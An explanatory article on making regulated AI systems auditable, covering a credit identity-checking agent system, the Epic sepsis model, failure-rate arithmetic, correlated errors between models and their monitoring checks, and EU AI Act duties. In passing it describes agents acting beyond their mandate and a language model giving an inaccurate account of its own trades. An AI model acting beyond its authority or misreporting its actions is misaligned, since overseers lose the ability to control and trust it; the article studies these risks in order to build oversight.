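# Designing regulated AI systems to be auditable and defensible, before and after deployment

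## What it means for an AI system to be auditable and defensible

Lenders, hospitals, transport operators and other regulated organisations use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, and remain answerable for them. An AI system is *auditable* if an outsider can establish from records what it did and under which rules. It is *defensible* if the evidence behind it is good enough to justify a decision to a regulator, a court or the person affected. Both terms apply to the whole system of software, records and people around a model.

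A dispute from Austria shows what such a justification involves. A mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled that the firm had failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court that had to enforce this ruling then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm must provide in practice. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the Court of Justice's judgment, handing over an algorithm is not enough, and the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

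The word "actually" carries most of the difficulty. By the time a refused applicant complains, months may have passed, the vendor may have updated the model and the lender may have rewritten its policy. Somebody then has to work out:

- which model produced the result, from which data, and under which version of the policy;
- who could have intervened, and whether anyone did;
- whether the reason in the refusal letter was the real one.

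### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into predictions, text or proposed actions. An *AI system* is the model together with the data sources, tools, rules, interfaces, records and people around it. The distinction matters to the applicant because a system using the same model can refuse them on Monday and accept them on Tuesday if a member of staff changes the cut-off score overnight.

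Law and research use the terms "AI model" and "AI system" loosely. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model. It proposes defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A recital in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (*AI Act Documents*) similarly gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs before it becomes a system. The boundary between model and system can decide who is to blame. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat over obscene output, and attributed the fault to the application's own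 components rather than the underlying model.

The question of who could have intervened is about controls. A *control* is a mechanism that prevents, limits, detects or corrects unwanted behaviour, such as a cap on the size of a loan or a reviewer who can overturn a refusal. A *control point* is a place in the system that every consequential action must pass through, where a person or a program checks the action, allows or stops it, and records it. A familiar example from network security is a gateway that inspects, authorises and logs each request, and that the software behind it cannot bypass.

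*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that AI agents do not come with such a gateway. An agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, plans a task and calls outside tools to carry it out. The model makes these calls in the middle of its reasoning, and there is not necessarily anything between its choice and the effect, so engineers have to choose where to put the control point.

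A reviewer needs records to reconstruct a decision. Most software already keeps *logs*, which are automatic records of events, usually kept for running and debugging the system. Even a complete log may not show which events belong to one applicant. An *evidence record* is a structured record of one decision, designed so that a reviewer can reconstruct its basis. Every step of the decision carries a *case identifier*, a shared reference that lets the reviewer connect the steps. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) adds that the record should be *tamper-evident*, meaning that a reviewer can detect later changes, and should remain usable when some information is missing.

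According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, a reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. This test of completeness suits credit just as well. None of the studies in the survey recorded everything the test requires.

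"From the records alone" rules out asking the agent. A language model will readily explain a decision, but its explanation can differ from the process that led to it. Ren and colleagues therefore rank the agent's own reasoning lowest on their scale of evidence, alongside what auditors call management representation, which is what managers say about their own business. In their hypothetical example, the agent's account shows a holding of 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800.

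An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use, so it covers more than one decision. Engineers call it a *safety case* when the claim is about safety. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a defined property, with limits on the property's value, the uncertainty, the period and the conditions. With illustrative figures, a claim might be "Over the next year, for applicants in the United States, the identity check will pass fewer than one forged document in a thousand, with 95 percent confidence." "The identity check is reliable" doesn't meet the definition because it states none of these limits.

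Evidence is the data the argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument must be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so a single false premise makes it unsound. The standard does not cover the vocabulary for assuring a service in continuous operation, such as a credit-checking system.

### Safe, consistent and controlled

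An assurance case can include claims about many properties. Three of them recur in regulated work, and a system can have one without the others.

A system is *safe* if it keeps harm within a stated limit. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tampered with one day's headlines before trading models read them, swapping in look-alike characters and adding hidden text. The tampering reduced the models' annual return by 3.67 points on average and by 17.70 points in the worst case. If a firm had set its limit at five points, the average loss would be acceptable but the worst would not. Without a limit, the firm could not say whether its system was safe. The limit also has to name the harm and the people who bear it. For example, an identity check that rejected every applicant would stop all fraud, but it would also deny service to every honest customer.

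A *consistent* system treats like cases alike, and its operators can repeat its runs. Two applicants with the same income, history and documents should get the same answer, and so should one application run twice through the same version of the system. However, Ren and colleagues report that language-model agents do not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs. Vendors also update the models they host, so the configuration a firm validated may not be the one now running.

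Beng Ee Lim and Mert Zamir, who build AI tools for medical-device and life-science companies, describe a related fault in Cognitive World's *AI in Regulated Industries*: a user asks the same question twice and gets different supporting documents. An engineer might accept that, but it is a warning sign for a compliance team because consistency is part of due diligence. Repeatable results do not guarantee equal treatment, though, since a system could consistently mark down everyone with a hyphenated surname.

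A system is *controlled* if it cannot exceed its mandate. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert of FINRA, the body that oversees US broker-dealers, lists among the risks of AI agents that they may act beyond the scope and authority their users intended, and that their multi-step reasoning is difficult to trace. In the identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues describe, the agents at first ran under accounts with much wider permissions than any single case needed. Nobody had found any abuse, but this was still an audit problem because a clean log shows only that an agent did not go beyond its task, and the institution had to show that it could not have done so.

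Even a well-drafted mandate leaves gaps, because an agent can use a permitted tool for an improper purpose. Tallam adds that a sequence of actions can be impermissible even when each step is allowed, as when an agent reads a confidential file and later sends a message outside the company.

### A perfect record of a wrong decision

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against standards fixed in advance. The paper distinguishes this from transparency, which is the availability of information about the system's design, data and use, and from explainability, which makes the system's workings understandable to people. Both help an auditor, but a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable, provided its documentation, data trail and logs are available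 to examine.

An audit's credibility also depends on the auditor's independence. An organisation's own audit team can find and fix faults early, but outsiders trust its findings less, partly because organisations rarely share them.

A defensible decision also has to be a good one. If a system misreads a date of birth and refuses the wrong person, no one can defend the decision, even if the record shows exactly which documents the system read, which policy it applied and who approved the result. Guda and colleagues state that their own design has this limit, since a chain of evidence that a reviewer can reconstruct completely may still record an incorrect identity decision. In that case, reviewers can use the record to find the mistake.

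The opposite failure is a correct answer that nobody can support. In Cognitive World, Lim and Zamir describe an audit in which an AI-generated summary was accurate, but when the auditor asked where one requirement came from, the system's only answer was "based on FDA [US Food and Drug Administration] guidance". The team had to review the entire submission again by hand. The story is second-hand, and Lim and Zamir are in the business of fixing such problems, so it illustrates the failure but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

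A lender's stated reason for refusing an applicant can be plausible, and even sufficient to justify the refusal, without being the actual reason. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on credit notices, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender combines automated scoring with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. A lender whose records don't show which stage that was cannot be sure that the reasons in its letter are accurate.

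### An identity-checking system for consumer credit

Guda and colleagues describe a system that performs Know Your Customer checks, the identity checks that financial firms make on new customers, for a US consumer credit product. Its AI agents replaced a mix of manual work and fixed rules that handled about 100 cases a day and took a median of two to three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases reached a result the same day. The rest went to human reviewers, who finished within a week, so some of those applicants may have waited longer than they would have before. These shares exclude roughly one applicant in nine, who never entered the process because they lacked the two active contact channels the product required. With them included, about seven in ten applicants got a same-day result. The figures come from a single deployment in which Guda and colleagues took part, and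 outsiders cannot check them because the institution keeps its internal audit records confidential.

In the system's later form, a case meets its parts in roughly this order:

1. At intake the applicant supplies documents and contact details, and the system opens a case with its own identifier.
2. An extraction stage pulls out only the fields that the check needs. A redaction proxy, a program that sits between the institution and the model, then removes personal details or replaces them with tokens. The model never receives the original documents.
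3. The system looks up the lender's verification policy in a store of versions that a human reviewer has approved.
4. An orchestrating agent coordinates four sub-agents. One verifies the identity document, one fetches data from a credit bureau, one checks whether the policy on ACH payments (US bank-to-bank transfers) applies, and one determines whether the applicant needs further verification. The model behind them runs on a third party's servers.
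5. Whenever an agent needs an outside service, it calls a tool, and the call goes through one layer of software that checks the agent's permission and records the call under the case identifier. This layer is the control point.
6. The orchestrating agent assembles a recommendation to pass, refer or reject, with the reasons for it.
7. Human reviewers take the referred cases, among them those that turn on information outside the extracted fields.
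8. Separate stores keep the case context, the policy versions and the audit evidence. Applicants who did not get approval receive a letter within a week.

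## Why a good model is not enough

A lender shopping for an identity-checking model will usually see its accuracy first, because accuracy is a single number that vendors advertise. Maheshwari (2026), who validates models at Flagstar Bank, argues in *The House of AI* that a generative system in a regulated firm should be judged on whether its results are defensible, reproducible and reliable under scrutiny, however good its demonstration looks. He argues by analogy with plumbing and wiring and offers no data.

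Four arguments of unequal strength support his view: average accuracy does not justify an individual decision, people can misuse a sound model, many failures start outside the model, and testing alone cannot show that a failure is very rare.

### Average accuracy and the individual case

If an identity check is right in 95 cases out of 100 and handles 100 cases a day, it gets about five applicants wrong every day. The accuracy rate doesn't show which five, or whether an applicant who complains is one of them. Guda and colleagues also note that a US lender can't meet its duty to give accurate reasons if it can't trace a score to an identifiable decision process, "regardless of the score's accuracy".

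An average also hides whether errors recur on the same tasks or vary from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. The agent attempts each task several times, and the task is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks.

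Two agents can both be 80 percent accurate but fail in different ways. One always succeeds on typed documents and always fails on handwritten ones, which make up a fifth of the applications, and its consistency is 1. The other has an 80 percent chance of success on every application, and its consistency is 0.36. A lender can send handwritten documents to a human reviewer and trust the first agent with the rest. It can't divide the work this way with the second agent, because any application might be one of the failures. Accuracy also gives the same weight to a badly formatted answer and a deleted database.

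*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. It also counts it as a success when a system detects that its evidence is incomplete and refers the case to a person, so a system can become more reliable by this standard while answering fewer cases.

The argument is strongest where the organisation owes someone a reason for a decision. A hospital alert that only prompts a nurse to check a patient needs less justification in each case, because the nurse makes her own assessment. The model's average performance matters a good deal in that setting, because it determines how many patients she checks unnecessarily.

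### Sound models in the wrong use

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with other US bank regulators in April 2026, says that even a "fundamentally sound model" with accurate outputs can carry high risk if it is "misapplied or misused". The guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, but this reasoning applies to models of any kind.

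The regulators separate a model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, complexity and input data, from its materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much of the business relies on it. A credit score good enough for a €10 telephone contract could end up being used to decide mortgage applications. The model would be the same, but the applicants would differ and each mistake would cost far more. When a firm extends a model to a new use, the regulators advise it to analyse that use and check whether the existing controls still fit. To do this, the firm needs a written record of the model's purpose, since otherwise nobody can tell which uses are new.

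The guidance draws on supervisory experience and gives no count of misused models, so it supports the claim that misuse happens but doesn't show how often. If misuse is the user's fault, as a vendor might argue, then a lender using the model is responsible for it.

### The Epic sepsis model

It can be hard to tell a bad model from a misapplied one. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

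In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external test of the model, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The AUC was 0.63 after the team excluded scores produced after a clinician had already intervened. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays and still missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

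The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation of the gap. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply unevenly, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore predicted sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The two sides disagreed about what the model ought to predict; Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

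A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients supports Singh's explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports how often the model ranked patients with sepsis above the others, depending on which predictions the researchers counted:

- 87 percent with predictions from the whole hospital stay;
- 62 percent with predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis;
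- 53 percent with predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, so predictions are most useful before that point. The predictions made that early were barely better than chance.

Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

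Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. It beat the first version at every site, and its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, reasonably close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. However, when each hospital set its threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, and the thresholds ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different alarm rate.

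The measured performance of the second version of Epic's sepsis model still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

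### Failures outside the model

A poorly chosen alert setting can make even the right model perform badly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each stay by the patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately, which is closer to how clinicians see the alerts. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common remedy for alert fatigue. Tuttle and colleagues suspect that muting after early false alarms blocked later alerts that mattered.

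The 0.62 is lower than other sites' results, perhaps because Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients. But the muting rule alone caused the drop from 0.62 to 0.53, since the model and the patients were the same.

Staff also have to act on a model's alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model. It contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. A prospective study at several sites linked TREWS to lower mortality. The two systems also differ in their training data, prediction target and institutional support, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of involving staff in development.

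Pan and colleagues describe a failure in which no single part seems to be at fault. A maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that the company has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Similarly, agents in the identity-checking system applied a superseded policy until internal auditors noticed. Hand-offs between agents add further risks. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more breaches of authorisation in some hierarchies, even as the agents completed more tasks.

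To find such faults, Pan and colleagues look for failures at four levels:

1. technical components, including the model, its data and its retrieval system;
2. the operating loop, such as a skipped validation or a late referral to a person;
3. the agent's conduct, such as an action outside its authority;
4. the network of agents and the organisation that governs it.

They do not attribute every failure to causes outside the model. For example, they class the invented references in a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the government as mainly a component failure. They also decline to calculate failure rates from incident stories, because nobody recorded how many tasks the systems had performed without incident. The evidence therefore supports the claim that many failures lie outside the model, but not that most do.

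### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails in each case with probability p, and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which so clean a result would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A lender that wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

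| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| below 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 600 days |
| below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 82 years |

A single failure raises the requirement for the 1-in-1,000 claim from 3,000 trials to about 4,750. A good system can also easily fail the test. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a system whose true failure rate is half that would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains (2026)* considers a system with half the permitted failure rate and plans for two possible mistakes: accepting a system that is too unreliable and rejecting one that is reliable enough.

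A larger test can allow some failures. In a worked example, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety (2022)* aims to show, with 99.99 percent confidence, that a vehicle's software misses at most 2 stop signs in 1,000. With 100,000 test images, the software must miss fewer than 149, although a rate of 2 in 1,000 would be 200 misses. The images must also be a representative sample from German streets, so the result would not support a claim about French streets.

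Some failures must be so rare that testing cannot practically show they are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues give the US Federal Aviation Administration's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets this target by the 3/n rule would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

Trials of software must also test the system currently in use. Pan and colleagues warn that a change to a prompt, policy, model or tool can invalidate earlier results, and they advise retesting whatever the change affects. If a vendor updates its model every month, a lender that relies on live cases will finish its 3,000 trials just as the next update makes them out of date.

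This is the firmest of the four arguments because it follows from arithmetic, but it applies only to rare failures. A lender can test a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100 in an afternoon by replaying old cases with known answers. For rarer failures, it needs other evidence, such as a hard limit that makes the failure impossible or a second line of defence.

### What an independent check adds

Suppose a lender's model proposes a forbidden action, such as approving an applicant without a valid identity document, in 1 in 200 cases. At 100 cases a day, this happens about once every two days. The lender adds a check that misses 1 in 100 of these proposals. If the model and the check fail independently, a forbidden action gets through in 1 in 20,000 cases, or about once every 200 days.

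Now suppose the check misses 20 percent of the proposals because it shares the model's blind spots. A forbidden action then gets through in 1 case out of 1,000, or once every ten days. The check might still miss only 1 in 100 on ordinary test cases, so the lender would not expect this.

A weak correlation is enough to cause it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the rate at which two models that judge the same claims are wrong together:

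joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For the lender, p₁ is 0.005, and p₂ is 0.01 if the check would overlook a forbidden action in 1 case out of 100. The result is 1 in 20,000 with no correlation and 1 in 1,000 with a correlation of only 0.14.

Correlations of this size seem to be normal. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight language models in pairs, and the errors in their answers correlated at about 0.25. Choosing the second model from a different family barely helped. When they read the models' internal activations instead of their answers, mixing families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. These models made far more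 mistakes than the lender's, so the correlations may not apply exactly to the lender's models.

Other studies also found that different models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

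A check is more likely to be independent if it uses information that the model did not supply. *The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)* argues that in AI code review, a model without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself. A few lines of ordinary code that check the case file for a valid document number do not share a language model's blind spots, though they may have their own.

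The lender should also measure how often the check misses forbidden actions that its own model proposes. By the 3/n rule, the check must catch all of 300 such proposals to show a miss rate below 1 in 100. If the model makes one every two days, collecting 300 would take 600 days, so testers have to provoke them with difficult cases.

### Objections

Controls largely cannot make up for a poor model. If the lender's model proposed a forbidden action in 1 case out of 5, the same independent check would stop about 20 a day, and someone might have to sort out each one. It would still let one through every five days. The sepsis studies support the same conclusion. Wong and colleagues write that silencing strategies can reduce the number of alerts but "cannot improve alert accuracy". A nurse who screens every alert can dismiss false alarms, but she will not find the patients the model never flagged.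 A good model is therefore necessary, and the four arguments show only that it is not sufficient.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it also requires record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. A high score on one requirement does not make up for the absence of another. The appropriate level of accuracy also depends on the use. The first Epic model scored 87 or 53 percent on the same patients, depending on when the researchers measured it, and only the lower figure reflects warnings given before doctors suspected anything.

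Documentation can displace safety work, since an engineer filling in a template could be fixing a fault instead. The TechTarget guest article *How CIOs should architect trust in AI* argues, without data, that committees and documentation cannot create trust that the system's design does not support. Guda and colleagues describe how automated checks can also fail. If the designers forget to include a field in the record, an automatic test for completeness will pass every record that lacks it. The concern about displacing safety work justifies dropping documents that nobody uses, but not the record of which policy the system applied, because without that record the engineer may not know that there is a fault to fix.

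Finally, more capable models may need fewer checks. As models make fewer mistakes, checks will catch less, and some will no longer be worth running. But Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models released over two years and found only small gains in reliability despite large gains in accuracy. Newer models may do better, but they will still follow an outdated policy if the system supplies one.

More capable models may also weaken the remaining checks. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* reports the same trend. To remove the check from the earlier example without being worse off, a lender needs a model that, on its own, proposes a forbidden action in at most 1 in 20,000 cases. Showing this takes about 60,000 cases with no forbidden proposals.

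## Working out what must be proved, and to whom

Several people may question a lender about the same system, and each wants something different. A refused applicant wants to know why. A bank examiner wants to see that the lender manages the risk of wrong decisions. In the EU, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, wants to know whether the system in use is the one its provider assessed. A log that satisfies the authority may be no use to the applicant, so designers have to start from each duty and the people who can enforce it.

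### From a duty to a component

A team can turn a legal duty into a design requirement in four steps:

1. Write down the duty and who can enforce it.
2. Turn the duty into a claim about the system that could prove false.
3. Decide what evidence would show whether the claim is true.
4. Name the component that must produce this evidence.

In the US, for example, Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give accurate reasons when they refuse credit. A lender might turn this duty into the claim "Every reason in a refusal letter is a factor that the system recorded when it decided the case." It could test the claim by comparing a sample of letters with the recorded factors, and by rerunning some cases with the stated factor changed. If a letter gives an expired passport as the reason, but the system still refuses the applicant when the case is rerun with a valid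 one, the expired passport was probably not the real reason, or not the only one. Language models do not reliably make the same decision on the same case, so the lender would need to run each version several times.

This evidence determines what the engineers have to build. When the orchestrating agent makes a decision, it must record its factors in fixed fields, and the program that drafts the letter must take its reasons only from those fields. If the fields are empty, the program holds the letter and passes the case to a person. Engineers can build and test this requirement, unlike "reasons must be accurate".

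A team that doesn't first state the claim it must prove can read that the law requires logs and simply buy a logging tool. Guda and colleagues report that the identity-checking system logged its tool calls, but nobody could trace them to the cases they belonged to. The claim "an auditor can find every tool call in a case from the case identifier" would have failed its first test.

Guda and colleagues condense their own duties into five rules that must hold in every case:

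- each consequential action carries the case identifier;
- an agent can use only the tools that its task allows;
- every step that depends on policy uses the currently approved version;
- no raw document or unredacted personal data reaches the model;
- a reviewer can reconstruct the whole decision from the case identifier.

Each rule has a component that enforces it, so a team building a similar system could adopt the list as a set of claims. But Guda and colleagues started from security threats and asked what the law adds to each one, so none of the five rules covers how often the system is wrong or whether anyone would notice if it got worse, although EU law imposes duties on both.

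### What the EU AI Act requires

Suppose the lender offers the same product in the EU. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. Annex I covers AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

An identity check alone might fall outside Annex III, but this system also fetches credit-bureau data and can recommend a rejection, so a cautious lender would treat it as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a provider that considers a listed system harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules must still document that assessment before release, and authorities can ask to see it.

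The Act divides its duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that builds its own system and runs it under its own name is both. A lender that buys one depends on its vendor for much of the evidence.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them throughout the system's life. Article 11 requires technical documentation to be written before release and kept up to date. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

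The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications (unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose), and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, so a lender has to derive its own fields from the purposes the records must serve.

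Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* divides this into separate obligations, including that overseers can monitor the system and that they understand its outputs well enough not to over-rely on them. Guda and colleagues add that the duty grows with the system's autonomy, and that overseers need actual authority to halt the system, so a reviewer with a dashboard but no means of stopping a letter would not be enough.

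The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 elements of a quality management system, from design procedures to a framework showing which staff are accountable for what. A provider, such as a bank, that already follows EU financial rules on internal governance meets most of Article 17 by doing so, but it must still set up the Act's risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

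Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless another law provides otherwise. In the running example, the model runs on a third party's servers, whose logs the lender may not control, so the lender's own tool layer has to record what went out and what came back. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose competent overseers, to suspend a system that appears to present a risk, and to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

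The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, to check that it still complies.

A system's documentation may have readers beyond the market surveillance authority. Under the amended Act, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain it through that authority in accessible language and machine-readable form, which would rule out scanned printouts.

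For the identity-checking system, the four steps might produce the following table. The claims and their limits are illustrations.

| Duty | Claim to be proved | Evidence | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reasons (Regulation B) | Every reason in a letter is a factor on record for that case | Comparison of letters with recorded factors; reruns with one factor changed | Orchestrating agent and letter program |
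| Risk management (Article 9) | Every foreseeable harm has an owner, a limit and a working control | Risk list with a test result for each control | Risk register, linked to the control tests |
| Logging (Article 12) | The approved version handled every case, within its intended purpose | Model, prompt and policy versions for each case | Tool layer |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A reviewer can stop any case before the letter goes out | Timed drills; records of past interventions | Review screen and halt control |
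| Accuracy (Article 15) | The check rejects fewer than 1 in 100 genuine applicants, for every document type | Replays of old cases with known answers | Test set and test runner |
| Quality management (Article 17) | No policy takes effect without a named person's approval | Comparison of approvals with the versions in use | Policy store |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | The lender can retrieve any case throughout the retention period | Regular retrieval of randomly chosen old cases | Audit store |
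| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The lender would notice a doubling of wrongful rejections within a month | Monthly error figures; deliberately planted errors | Monitoring service, fed by reviews and complaints |

Technical documentation has no row because it is the file in which the provider presents the others. Records joined by a case identifier supply evidence for at least five of the eight rows, so a fault in the identifier would damage the evidence for all those rows. The accuracy row needs about 300 error-free trials for each document type by the 3/n rule, which is more than it appears to need.

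### Dates and standards

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include credit systems, and set 2 August 2028 as the start for Annex I products. Systems already on the market have their own transitional rules.

The new dates cover every EU duty in the table except post-market monitoring (Article 72), which is in a different chapter of the Act and so formally keeps the general date of 2 August 2026. This probably makes little difference in practice, since the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until the new dates.

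Legislators blamed the delay partly on late standards. Once the European Commission has cited a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but Article 17 then requires them to set out how.

The first standard for the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal cited it. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the announcement by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, claims that it "changes everything", which is an overstatement. The standard is aimed at Article 17 and gives a provider a recognised way to organise its work, but the bodies are still preparing other standards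 on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A bank that uses the concession for financial institutions may also gain less from EN 18286, because it only has to take the standard into account.

The draft logging standard, CEN's prEN 18229-1 (*AI trustworthiness framework*), is further behind. It went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN expects to publish it on 30 May 2027. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

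This definition concerns the system rather than the individual. A log could satisfy it by showing that version 14 ran throughout March as approved, without showing why it refused a particular applicant, so the table has separate rows for logging and for accurate reasons.

Under the draft, the provider examines each hazardous situation it has identified, and the characteristics of that situation determine which extra traceability requirements apply. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs for as long as it takes to identify the harm and trace its cause. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights. So if discriminatory refusals deprived applicants of the chance to buy a home, and the pattern emerged only after two years, six months of logs would be far too little.

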